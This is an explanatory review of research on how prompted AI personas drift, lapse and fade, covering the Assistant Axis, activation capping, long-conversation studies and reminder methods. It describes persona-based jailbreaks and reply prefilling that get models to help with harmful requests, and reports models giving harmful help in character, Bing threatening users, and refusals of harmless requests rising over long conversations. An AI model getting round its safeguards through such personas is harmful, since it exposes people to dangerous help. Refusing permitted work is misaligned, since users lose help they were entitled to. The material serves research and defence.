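Lu and colleagues used the axis to track the default assistant through long conversations, with another language model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about personal troubles, and philosophical talk about AI. The model under study had no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user, in case one model's habits affected the result.

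In coding and writing conversations, the three models mostly stayed within the assistant's range, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three away from the assistant, and the philosophical ones had the largest effect on Llama.

Where an answer falls on the axis seems to depend mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on a slow build-up of drift. A statistical model given only the text of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant persona, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

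In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be a broker of illegal trading information, and its activations moved far from those of the default assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved them further away, while requests for practical explanations brought them back. Qwen had complied with earlier unethical requests, but after enough explanations it refused a request about fake passports in half of the sampled answers. A model might similarly chat as a ship's cook but write code as the default assistant, though this is only one conversation and the explanations were about investing, not programming.

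Earlier turns still have some influence. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to speak as a conscious being. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored internal states for the model's past replies along the Assistant Axis. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original states, and a language model every time with the edited ones. In this conversation, at least, the persona depended partly on the model's stored states from earlier replies.

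*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) may have found part of the mechanism behind emotional drift. The study applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to the small model Gemma 3 4B. One feature was active in nearly all answers from three prompted personas (a janitor, a factory robot and a dog), but in only 4.3 per cent of the default assistant's answers. When users expressed stress, it was active in 23 per cent of the assistant's answers, and some replies became theatrical, with stage directions. In longer conversations, Gemma entered this state at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B moved into it over several turns.

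Distance from the assistant is a poor guide to which character has replaced it. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. The drift experiments also don't show how well a prompted persona lasts through a long conversation, because they started from the default assistant.

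### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues proposed a way to keep a model near its default character, which they call activation capping. It leaves the activations alone while their projection onto the Assistant Axis is normal, and raises the projection to a minimum when it falls too low:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the difference is 3 − 5 = −2, so the formula adds 2v to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is 8, it is already above the minimum and the formula adds nothing.

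They set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, close to the default assistant's average. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested capping with persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a character likely to agree to harmful requests. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.5 per cent for the same requests without a jailbreak.

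Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. A few settings raised some scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, so new tests might give less favourable results. None of the four tests involved writing code.

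Capping holds the model close to the default assistant, so it would be of limited use to a company that wants a chatbot to stay a sarcastic friend. It doesn't necessarily remove the persona, since Qwen still agreed to play the information broker under capping, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused. Capping might suit a company that wants to keep a character's manner but not its morals, though a character far from the assistant, such as a ghost, would probably lose some of its manner too.

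### How far one direction goes

Later work supports the existence of the Assistant Axis but disputes how much of a persona it describes. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Axis*, mapped 75 social roles, from a worried parent to the president of the World Bank. The main direction of variation among these roles was the scale at which each one operates, from individuals to global institutions, and it accounted for 52.6 per cent of the variation in Qwen 3 8B. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was only 0.23 in that model and 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used another set of personas and found that the main direction reflected how much a persona constrained the model's behaviour.

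These results cast doubt on the idea that likeness to the assistant is the main way in which all personas differ. Even in Lu and colleagues' original study, all the persona directions together explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chat. The results don't contradict that study, because principal component analysis picks out the largest differences among the chosen roles, and the roles in a list with many ghosts and bards will differ mostly in how unlike an assistant they are.

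The axis also changes with the language of the conversation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed it separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two separate computations of the English axis had a similarity of 0.969. Capping with a threshold set from English would alter even the default assistant's normal state in all 30 other languages. But the choice of axis made little practical difference when they steered the model away from the assistant under a jailbreak. The model gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own axis than with the English one.

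In the more detailed account by Danilov and colleagues, a prompted persona keeps many of the assistant's features and adds its own. One feature, which made the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of answers from the assistant and from all four personas, including a dog. Features that gave each persona its own content and tone appeared mostly in later layers. The overlap with the assistant fits the idea of persona leakage, although characters in stories that the model wrote on request largely lacked the assistant's features. This evidence is early, since it comes from four personas in one small model and a partial check in Llama.

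### Whether a shared direction reaches code

A persona can affect tasks its prompt never mentions through directions in the network that influence many kinds of answer. Beckmann and Butlin call persona vectors "gateway features" because a position along one of them brings out a wide range of behaviour that the network had already learned. Their main evidence comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples, which changes a model more deeply than a prompt does. They also cite a finding that one direction tracks which tasks the current character likes, responding to creative writing when the model is the default assistant and to writing phishing emails when it is an evil character.

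The directions also overlap. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) compared eight persona vectors and found that they varied in only about two to four independent ways. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies interference between vectors as the main obstacle to setting several traits at once. In Feng and colleagues' study, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" pointed partly the same way, perhaps because the two traits occur together in written text. A prompt for a nervous character might therefore also make a model slightly careless, which could introduce bugs.

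None of this shows that a persona changes the code a model writes. In the drift experiments, coding requests kept models close to the default assistant, so a persona might lose much of its influence when the model starts to program. But those models had no persona prompt, and a strong one might keep the model in character. Even if the projection moved while the model was writing a function, the shift might affect only the comments.

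A researcher could test whether the Assistant Axis carries a persona's effect on coding by giving a model a persona that measurably worsens its code, then capping its activations along that axis while it writes. If the code recovered, and the same cap made no difference to code written without a persona, the axis would carry at least part of the effect. If the code stayed worse, the persona would be acting through some other part of the network's activity.

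## Occasional answers that are out of character

A model samples each answer from a range of possible answers, so a persona prompt makes in-character answers likely but doesn't guarantee them. Even if a model prompted to act as a sarcastic friend is almost always sarcastic, a company with enough users will eventually see it give a polite reply.

### Temperature

The network gives each possible next token a score, z. The software converts the scores into probabilities, where T is the temperature:

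P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j

Suppose the sarcastic friend's reply can begin only with "Oh", which leads into a sarcastic remark, or "Certainly", which leads into a polite one. If "Oh" scores 3 points higher, the software picks "Certainly" about 4.7 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the gap doubles, and the figure falls to about 0.25 per cent. At temperature 2 the figure rises to about 18 per cent.

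One early word can set the tone of the whole answer. Marks and colleagues note that people often get a model to help with a harmful request by writing the first words of its reply, such as an agreement to help. The model then continues in a way that fits those words. A reply that happens to open with "Certainly" will probably stay polite for the same reason.

Lowering the temperature reduces lapses only where the in-character token has the highest score. If an out-of-character token such as "Certainly" scores highest for a question, the persona fails on that question every time at temperature zero.

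### The arithmetic of rare lapses

If each answer has a probability p of being out of character, and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one out-of-character answer in n answers is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2 per cent rate and 50 answers, the chance is 64 per cent.

A test can also miss lapses that occur only occasionally. If the true lapse rate is 2 per cent, a developer who reads 60 answers has about a 30 per cent chance of finding no lapses. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the chance is still nearly 5 per cent. As a rule of thumb, n answers without a lapse suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent with that confidence therefore takes about 300 answers without a lapse.

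An average rate can hide large differences between questions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query its own probability of producing a behaviour, so the chance of seeing it at least once across n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The paper found that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. A persona that lapses on 2 per cent of answers to 50 questions might lapse occasionally on all of them, or every time on just one. In the second case, a tester who left that question out would never see a lapse, however many answers they sampled. Testing therefore needs a wide range of questions as well as repeated samples of each.

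Jones and colleagues also used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the probability for the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They studied harmful answers, but a company could try the same method on lapses from a persona.

### After the first lapse

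An out-of-character answer affects later answers in the same conversation because it becomes evidence about who is speaking. In the same way, the ship's cook who declines one request will probably decline the next. Answers in separate conversations are independent.

A model that has slipped out of character may well do so again. The best evidence for this comes from studies of mistakes on tasks, none of which measured a persona. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models made more errors as researchers put more errors into their earlier turns, and that larger models were no less affected. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), over 75 per cent of models' wrong choices repeated mistakes already in the conversation, although the researchers had picked those mistakes at random. The models also became more confident after seeing them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft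 generally continued to influence models on a number puzzle even when they had correctly judged it to be wrong, though one family of models recovered better.

Suppose the chance of a lapse is 2 per cent after an in-character answer and 50 per cent after a lapse. The chance of at least one lapse in 50 answers is still 64 per cent, the same as with a constant 2 per cent chance, because the higher chance applies only after the first lapse. But the expected number of lapses rises from 1 to about 1.9. A researcher who pooled all the answers would measure a lapse rate of about 3.8 per cent. If they then treated the answers as independent, they would wrongly predict at least one lapse in about 85 per cent of conversations. Recording when the first lapse occurs in each conversation avoids this error.

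A user who sees a lapse should probably regenerate the answer instead of complaining about it, because regenerating removes the lapse from the text the model has to continue.

### Measured rates

Recent estimates of how often personas lapse depend heavily on what researchers count. *PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) asked simulated people ten questions about basic facts such as their year of birth, work and children, then repeated the questions in a new conversation. Five groups of ten personas ran on Gemini 3 Flash with written profiles. At temperature 1, their new answers matched the old ones 79 to 92 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

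With random sampling turned off and the questions in a different order, the matches rose only to between 83 and 95 per cent, so most of the mismatches were not due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the order of the questions alone can change a persona's answers. Some mismatches may still be in character. If a profile doesn't mention children, for example, the model has to invent an answer, and both "none" and "two" fit. When the researchers repeated the questions within a single conversation, where the model could see its earlier answers, most groups were about as consistent as human participants, or more consistent.

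*Stable Personas* (2026) is more useful for studying rare cases because it includes about 350 separate conversations for each persona and prompt wording. Under one wording, a persona with low levels of ADHD symptoms averaged 0.90 on observer ratings, but one conversation scored 18.0, above the average for the moderate persona. The average and spread could result from about 7 per cent of conversations scoring 12 and the rest scoring zero, though other patterns are possible. Under a paraphrase of the same prompt, no conversation scored above 0.67, so such outliers probably occur in less than 1 per cent of conversations with that wording. The conversations came from several models, and one of them may have produced most of the high scores.

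Answers also vary a lot without being out of character. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight models write three self-introductions for each of 1,144 invented people. Differences between the people explained only 17 to 51 per cent of the variation in seven features of the language. The rest was among the three samples for the same person, so an unusual turn of phrase is weak evidence that the model has dropped the persona.

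### Lapses inside an answer

A single score for a whole answer can miss a lapse that lasts only a few sentences. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, had GPT-4o rate each sentence from 1 to 5 for a personality trait. They then calculated the share of sentences that fitted the persona, and measured consistency within each answer as follows:

consistency = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the sentence scores) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

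For a persona that is neither extroverted nor introverted, an answer whose four sentences all score 3 averages 3 and has a consistency of 1. An answer with scores of 5, 5, 1 and 1 also averages 3, but its consistency is 0 and none of its sentences fit the persona. The researchers found a similar contrast between two real essays by GPT-4o. One described a steady, unremarkable day, while the other swung between enjoying company and wanting to be alone.

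This example also shows a weakness of scoring sentences separately. A moderately extroverted person could plausibly enjoy a morning with friends and then need some quiet, so the second essay is arguably in character. The method works better for a trait that should be present throughout, such as bluntness.

Shin and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier, with 30 runs for each task and persona. For socially desirable personas such as "agreeable", an average of 93 to 98 per cent of GPT-4o's sentences fitted the persona, depending on the task. For the "neither" personas, the average was 19 to 40 per cent. For undesirable personas such as "careless", it was 82 per cent in interviews that asked about the trait directly, but 43 per cent in social media posts.

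The researchers also compared the spread of sentence scores across repeated answers to the same prompt. Consistency within answers correlated at only 0.44 with consistency between them. A model can thus write one answer that is consistent throughout and another that is equally consistent but in a noticeably different character.

### Causes of a lapse

Sampling alone can cause a lapse if the software picks an unlikely token that sends the answer in another direction. Other lapses come from a conflict between the persona and the task. It isn't obvious how a lighthouse keeper who dislikes fuss would answer a request for a detailed spreadsheet, so the model may answer as the default assistant instead. The persona can also conflict with the model's training, which is how Shin and colleagues explain the poor results for undesirable traits.

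A vague prompt can also produce apparent lapses. If the prompt asks for a ship's cook but doesn't specify a temperament, a user who meets a bitter cook after a week of cheerful ones may mistake the change for a lapse.

In rarer cases, the dialogue breaks down and the model stops playing any character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers asked an assistant to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and the output eventually degenerated into text resembling the model's pre-training data. In another example, a user's whole message to Claude Opus 4.5 was "{prompt}", a placeholder programmers use for a user's text. The model replied with many lines of Python, apparently continuing a script that calls Anthropic's service. Such scripts often put the placeholder between the same labels that mark the turns of a real conversation, which may explain why the model treated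 its input as code.

Repeated sampling helps to tell these causes apart:

| Cause | Same question, sampled again | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely draw | The lapse rarely returns | Rare lapses on many subjects |
| Conflict with the task | The lapse often returns | Lapses on similar tasks |
| Vague persona | Answers divide among a few plausible characters | Similar divisions wherever the prompt is silent |
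| Format breakdown | The lapse often returns | No lapses with ordinary messages |

### Many possible characters

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the vague persona with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot never settles on an object. They say the objects that fit its answers so far are in "superposition", meaning that all of them remain possible, and each new answer rules some out. They think of characters the same way. The possible continuations of a conversation form a branching tree, and sampling follows one path through it, so on this view a chatbot is more like an improviser than an actor who has studied a part.

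Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested whether models settle on a secret in advance. A model hosted a game of Hangman, and after four turns the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In the first branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed in the first branch and no other. Four open models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games when they could see only the public conversation, and in 82 to 98 per cent when they could also see their private reasoning from earlier turns. A model can therefore commit to a choice if it writes it down somewhere it can read later, which some newer chat systems allow.

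Consistent answers don't prove that a model made such a choice. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, simulated hosts for a game in which a player guesses a secret five-digit number. One host had a number, while the other had none and gave answers that left at least one number possible. Players needed an average of 5.92 guesses against either host. Real chatbots may be much less consistent. In each of five games, ChatGPT Voice said it had picked a number and then contradicted its own answers by the seventh turn.

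Only the details that a persona prompt leaves out are like the secret number, because the prompt itself stays in the model's context throughout the conversation. If a company wants its ship's cook to have the same home town in every conversation, it should put the town in the prompt.

### What one odd answer can show

Suppose Edda, the invented lighthouse keeper, replies one day, "I have never seen a lighthouse, and I am tired of pretending." The answer might briefly reveal a truer character, come from a second character that the prompt allows, or be noise.

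Many people had a similar reaction in February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told others it loved them. Shanahan and colleagues explain such behaviour as role-play based on familiar stories, such as those about rejected lovers and rogue machines. They argue that a base model has no "true authentic voice" underneath its characters. Marks and colleagues are less certain about trained assistants and leave open whether the network has aims of its own. But Edda's answer would be weak evidence of such aims, because stories about artificial minds often include a similar confession. A model that had learned to continue those stories would sometimes produce one whether or not the network had such aims.

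Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sample is not enough to understand what caused a model's output. They keep the text up to a chosen point and generate the rest many times. With Edda, a researcher could first regenerate the whole answer a few hundred times to see how often the confession returns, then keep progressively more of the odd answer to find where the confession became likely. Chance is a good explanation if the probability of the confession jumped after one improbable word, but if it was already high before the first word, the cause lies in the prompt or the question.

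If out-of-character answers are noise, they would go wrong in unrelated ways, whereas a second character would tell much the same story each time and have other traits that fit it. The researcher should look for these patterns in fresh conversations, because even a random oddity can persist once it has appeared. They could measure that effect by inserting an odd answer and checking whether the model continues it as readily as one it produced itself.

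Evidence for a truer character would need to show the same character appearing under personas unrelated to Edda and with no persona at all, and show that its stated aims predict what the model does on other tasks. The default assistant is the character most likely to meet the first two conditions. Sampling can show how often a character appears and in what circumstances, but appearing often would not make it more genuine than the others.

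## Whether a prompted persona lasts through a long conversation

A prompted persona sometimes lapses, and it can also drift as a conversation gets longer. The prompt is still in the model's context at the fiftieth exchange, but by then much other text follows it.

### An early test with two chatbots

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, with one message from each per round. Each copy had its own system prompt. One played the user, and the other was under test. The researchers wrote 100 prompts, each with its own question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. To check the persona at a given round, they replaced the user's message with the question for the tested copy's prompt and generated the reply again. If the prompt was "Always reply in French",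 the question was what to do in London as a tourist, and the program estimated how much of the answer was in French.

In 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B with randomly paired prompts, the model followed its own prompt less and less, and the drop was significant within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never seen, apparently by picking up the behaviour from that copy's messages. GPT-3.5 also drifted from its prompt, and drift still occurred when the simulated user had no persona.

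These models are weak by today's standards. Many of the prompts were also instructions about language or format rather than character descriptions, and the later conference version's title refers to "instruction (in)stability" instead of persona drift.

### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on earlier tokens. A network has many attention heads. For each new token, every head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

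π = sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens

As the conversation grows, the model's attention is divided among more tokens. In one attention head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, π, the share of attention on the system prompt, stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one reply to the next. Li and colleagues also showed mathematically that, in a simplified network, the model's own tokens stay within a narrow range of directions set by the prompt, while a user's words can widen that range. They observed attention and persona declining together, but presented the causal link as a hypothesis.

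Their remedy, split-softmax, gives the prompt a larger share of attention. It raises π to a power k between 0 and 1, then rescales all the weights to match:

new weight of a prompt token = old weight × π^k / π

new weight of any other token = old weight × (1 − π^k) / (1 − π)

If the prompt receives 4 per cent of the attention and k is 0.5, the prompt's share rises to √0.04, or 20 per cent. The weight on each prompt token increases fivefold, and the weight on every other token falls by about a sixth. A smaller k has a stronger effect, and k = 1 changes nothing.

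Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages, and with a method that runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three lowered scores on the MMLU exam, so a fair comparison should be made at an equal loss in score. By that comparison, split-softmax preserved the persona at least as well as the other two. It worked better than repetition early in the conversation but worse later. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a company's model over the internet can't apply it.

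### A hundred rounds in character

When two models talk to each other, the effect of the conversation's length is hard to separate from the other model's influence. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Persistent Personas?* by fixing the user's messages in advance. They gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*. In the system prompt, they told the model to stay in character even if someone asked whether it was an AI. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99 per cent of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs.

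Half of the conversations were persona-directed, with interview questions about things like the character's childhood or favourite book. The other half were goal-oriented and used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers copied the history and added test questions to the copy. They did the same for models with no persona.

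Fidelity fell in both kinds of conversation. According to a judge model, answers matched the character's background and style less well and contained more remarks that broke the role. The decline was steeper in goal-oriented conversations, even when both kinds contained the same amount of text. In personality interviews, the models' answers moved from the character's traits towards those of the same model without a persona. Larger models lost less fidelity, but still a significant amount.

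The models were returning to the default assistant rather than breaking down. To show this, Luz de Araujo and colleagues searched for word patterns that distinguished answers given in character from answers given without a persona. For example, "Magnificent" marked Gemini's answers as Gaston, while "As an AI" marked the default assistant's. By the last round, they found 41 per cent fewer of these patterns than at the start, so the characters had faded considerably but not disappeared.

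The test questions also covered behaviour that the personas did not mention. At the start, models in character answered general requests, such as converting a decimal number to binary, less well than models without a persona. In the interviews, this gap closed as the conversation went on. In goal-oriented conversations, quality rose and then fell, with or without a persona. The judge model's ratings are weak evidence here because they agreed with a human rater's only slightly more than chance. IFBench is more reliable because a program checks whether each answer obeys an exact rule, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Models in character scored below the baseline on IFBench in most rounds, but their scores mostly did not change significantly over the conversation.

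The safety results were also mixed. In the first round, models in character were more likely than the baseline to help with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. Over the conversation, they refused more of the harmful requests and came closer to the baseline. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone as painfully as possible, but refused it after 102 rounds. In the interviews, however, refusals of harmless requests increased. The same model, playing the witch Mary Sibley, helped to stage a massacre for a television show in the first round but refused after 102. Some of these refusals may be in character. Gemini, playing the sharp-tongued teenager Juno MacGuff, refused to give Minnie Mouse's address, saying that Juno was not a Disney character's personal assistant.

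### Long coding sessions

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the default assistant's character changes over a long coding-agent session, which may involve hours of running commands and editing files. The study assigned no persona, so its results concern the character that a model returns to when a prompted persona fades.

Volunteers donated 57 long sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The main one has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps, which include actions such as running a command. At each of 12 points in this session, the researchers gave a model the text up to that point, followed by an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" They left the answers out of the session so that one question couldn't influence the next. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same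 length, divided into the same turns. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (states a personal preference outright) to 3 (gives the default assistant's usual disclaimer that it has none). The drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 drifted by at least 0.3 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.72, GPT-5 by 0.28 and Llama 3.3 70B not at all. Among models added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. A model can drift very little and still not sound like a standard assistant. Claude Opus 4.1 barely drifted, but it scored only 0.88 even after filler, so it was already expressing preferences freely.

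Every model in the main comparison was continuing a transcript from Claude Code, so models from other companies may partly have been imitating Claude. The measured drift also depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found that Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by about 0.17, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most than on how much they drifted.

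The drift did not build up gradually. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it after a single step, Haiku 4.5 after five and Sonnet 4.6 by the twenty-fifth. Compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, did not reset the drift. The average change across 169 compactions was −0.03.

Most of the drift was in how models talked about their tastes and experiences. Their answers about who they were barely changed, and their simple factual answers did not change. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single shell command and nothing else, four older Claude models broke the format 18 to 53 percentage points more often after a real session than after filler, and their answers were usually several times as long. Newer models mostly kept to strict formats, and there was no effect when the request specified the exact output, such as a given line of JSON.

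Ding and colleagues found no clear sign that drift made the coding worse. At 25 points in the session, they had three models choose the next action. The models' choices were closer to the recorded action when they were given the real session than when they were given an equally long extract from an unrelated one. The researchers attribute this to the file names and error messages in the real session rather than to drift. When they counted missing or unreadable actions as failures, the advantage was statistically significant for only one of the three models. On four new programming tasks with three attempts each, the session text had no consistent effect, though a test this small could miss a moderate effect.

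### When models talk to each other

Li and colleagues' finding that a chatbot can pick up its partner's persona matters for systems in which several models work together. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, to measure how far apart two answers were.

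When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a region typical of that model, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. This happened whatever the topic, and even when neither copy had a side to defend. When two different models debated, their final answers were on average 24 per cent closer together than those from their separate debates with themselves. Models differed in how far they moved towards their partners. On a scale from 0 (ending where the model would alone) to 1 (ending where its partner would), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners also started commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

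The models did not reliably keep to their assigned sides. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were assigned, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement ended up more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned that way without an assigned side, so its role may have matched its default opinion. A side in a debate is a much less detailed role than a character, but the results suggest that a persona's stability depends partly on the other model in the conversation.

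Some of the mirroring between models may come from how software presents the transcript. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) stored each conversation as a neutral record of who said what, then relabelled it before each reply so that the replying model's messages were marked as its own and the rest as its partner's. In a test with 50 personas and three models, this reduced drift in all three models, and human reviewers found no remaining cases of one model mirroring the other. The method would probably help little in an ordinary chat with one person, where the labels are already clear.

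### How much attention explains

Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that practical requests weakened a persona more than interviews did. This complicates attention decay as an explanation, because conversations of equal length should weaken a persona equally if drift depends only on how much text follows the prompt. But attention also depends on content, so a request for a recipe might draw more attention away from the prompt than a question about the character's childhood. Measuring π in both kinds of conversation would show whether it rises and falls with fidelity to the persona.

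Attention decay explains Ding and colleagues' results even less well, since the drift appeared within a few steps and filler of the same length did not cause it. But the drift was in the default assistant, which comes from training rather than from a prompt, so the results are not a direct test of whether a model stops attending to its prompt.

A second explanation comes from the persona selection model, which treats the whole conversation as evidence about the speaker. A hundred replies about recipes and travel plans suggest an ordinary assistant, even if the prompt described someone else, whereas interview questions keep eliciting replies in character. This would explain why drifting models return to the default assistant, and why they sometimes pick up a conversation partner's manner. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that the user's latest message largely determines how close a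 model is to its default character. The two explanations are compatible, since a prompt that receives less attention would also count for less as evidence.

### Reminders

If the persona is losing influence to newer text, the obvious remedy is to restate it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of restating a persona in 1,200 simulated conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models each played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, and after every four, judge models rated the symptoms visible in those messages on an established scale from 0 to 54.

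Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, meaning most of the symptoms had disappeared from the student's messages. The researchers tested a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt, and a repeat of the whole persona. They gave each one either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved by more than about four points, which made four methods. In a fifth, another model read the recent messages and the ratings for each symptom, then wrote a short instruction about the symptoms that had weakened. The table combines the results for the two kinds of timing.

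| Text added | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Whole persona | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| Instruction about what had slipped | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model of its persona only when a drift score crossed a threshold worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule. It also didn't reduce the number of reminders, because the score crossed the threshold so often.

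The 87 per cent figure probably overstates how well the last method works. The model that wrote the instructions had access to the judges' rating for each symptom, and the same judges then scored the outcome, so the instructions were tailored to the test. Some of the decline may also have been in character, since a student who has finished describing a bad lesson might show fewer symptoms in the next few messages. Naming the missing behaviour still seems sensible. If Edda the lighthouse keeper has become wordy, "Your last replies were long and apologetic; answer in one blunt sentence" gives the model more specific guidance than "Remember your persona."

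The software in this study removed each reminder after one reply. With the fixed schedule, scores fell by about five points over stretches without a reminder and hardly changed over stretches with one. Part of that difference comes from an early drop that occurred in every condition before any reminder, but the difference still suggests that the benefit wears off quickly. Giving five reminders instead of three reduced the overall decline only slightly.

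Ding and colleagues obtained a larger and longer-lasting effect by inserting a short exchange once into a coding session. The exchange included a statement that the model was an AI without aesthetic preferences and an example of answering with a bare command. In Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3, and the effect persisted for about 100 messages. The effect of repeating the session's original goal faded. But a high score is not surprising, because the inserted text practically supplies the answer that the judge rewards. Similar exchanges on unrelated topics, such as converting units, also raised the score to between 1.90 and 2.16. In a separate test of output formats, one of these unrelated exchanges helped almost exactly as much as the reminder. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having any short, disciplined exchange just before the question.

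In four Claude models, the reminder worked better as a recent user message than in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 3.00 with the user message and 2.57 with the system prompt. None of these remedies changes the model's weights, unlike fine-tuning a model to keep its persona.

### Whether spillover fades too

If a persona fades during a long task, its side effects on that task may fade too. In the ship's cook example, if drift halved the weight on the cook who cannot program, the refusal rate would fall from about 19 per cent to about 10. A test that asks for one function at the start of a conversation would then overstate the persona's effect on a day's work.

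The effects could also outlast the persona. If Edda writes the first file with one-letter variable names, the model may keep using them to match the existing code, long after the blunt remarks have stopped. A reminder that brings back the character may also bring back its side effects.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues provide the closest measurement, because they tracked fidelity and unrelated behaviour at the same points. As fidelity fell, the personas' effect on harmful requests shrank, as did their effect on general requests in the interviews. But the IFBench gap showed no clear trend, and at least one side effect, refusal of harmless requests, grew in the interviews. The test questions were separate from the preceding conversation, whereas each step in a long task builds on the last. Ding and colleagues studied such tasks, but without assigned personas.

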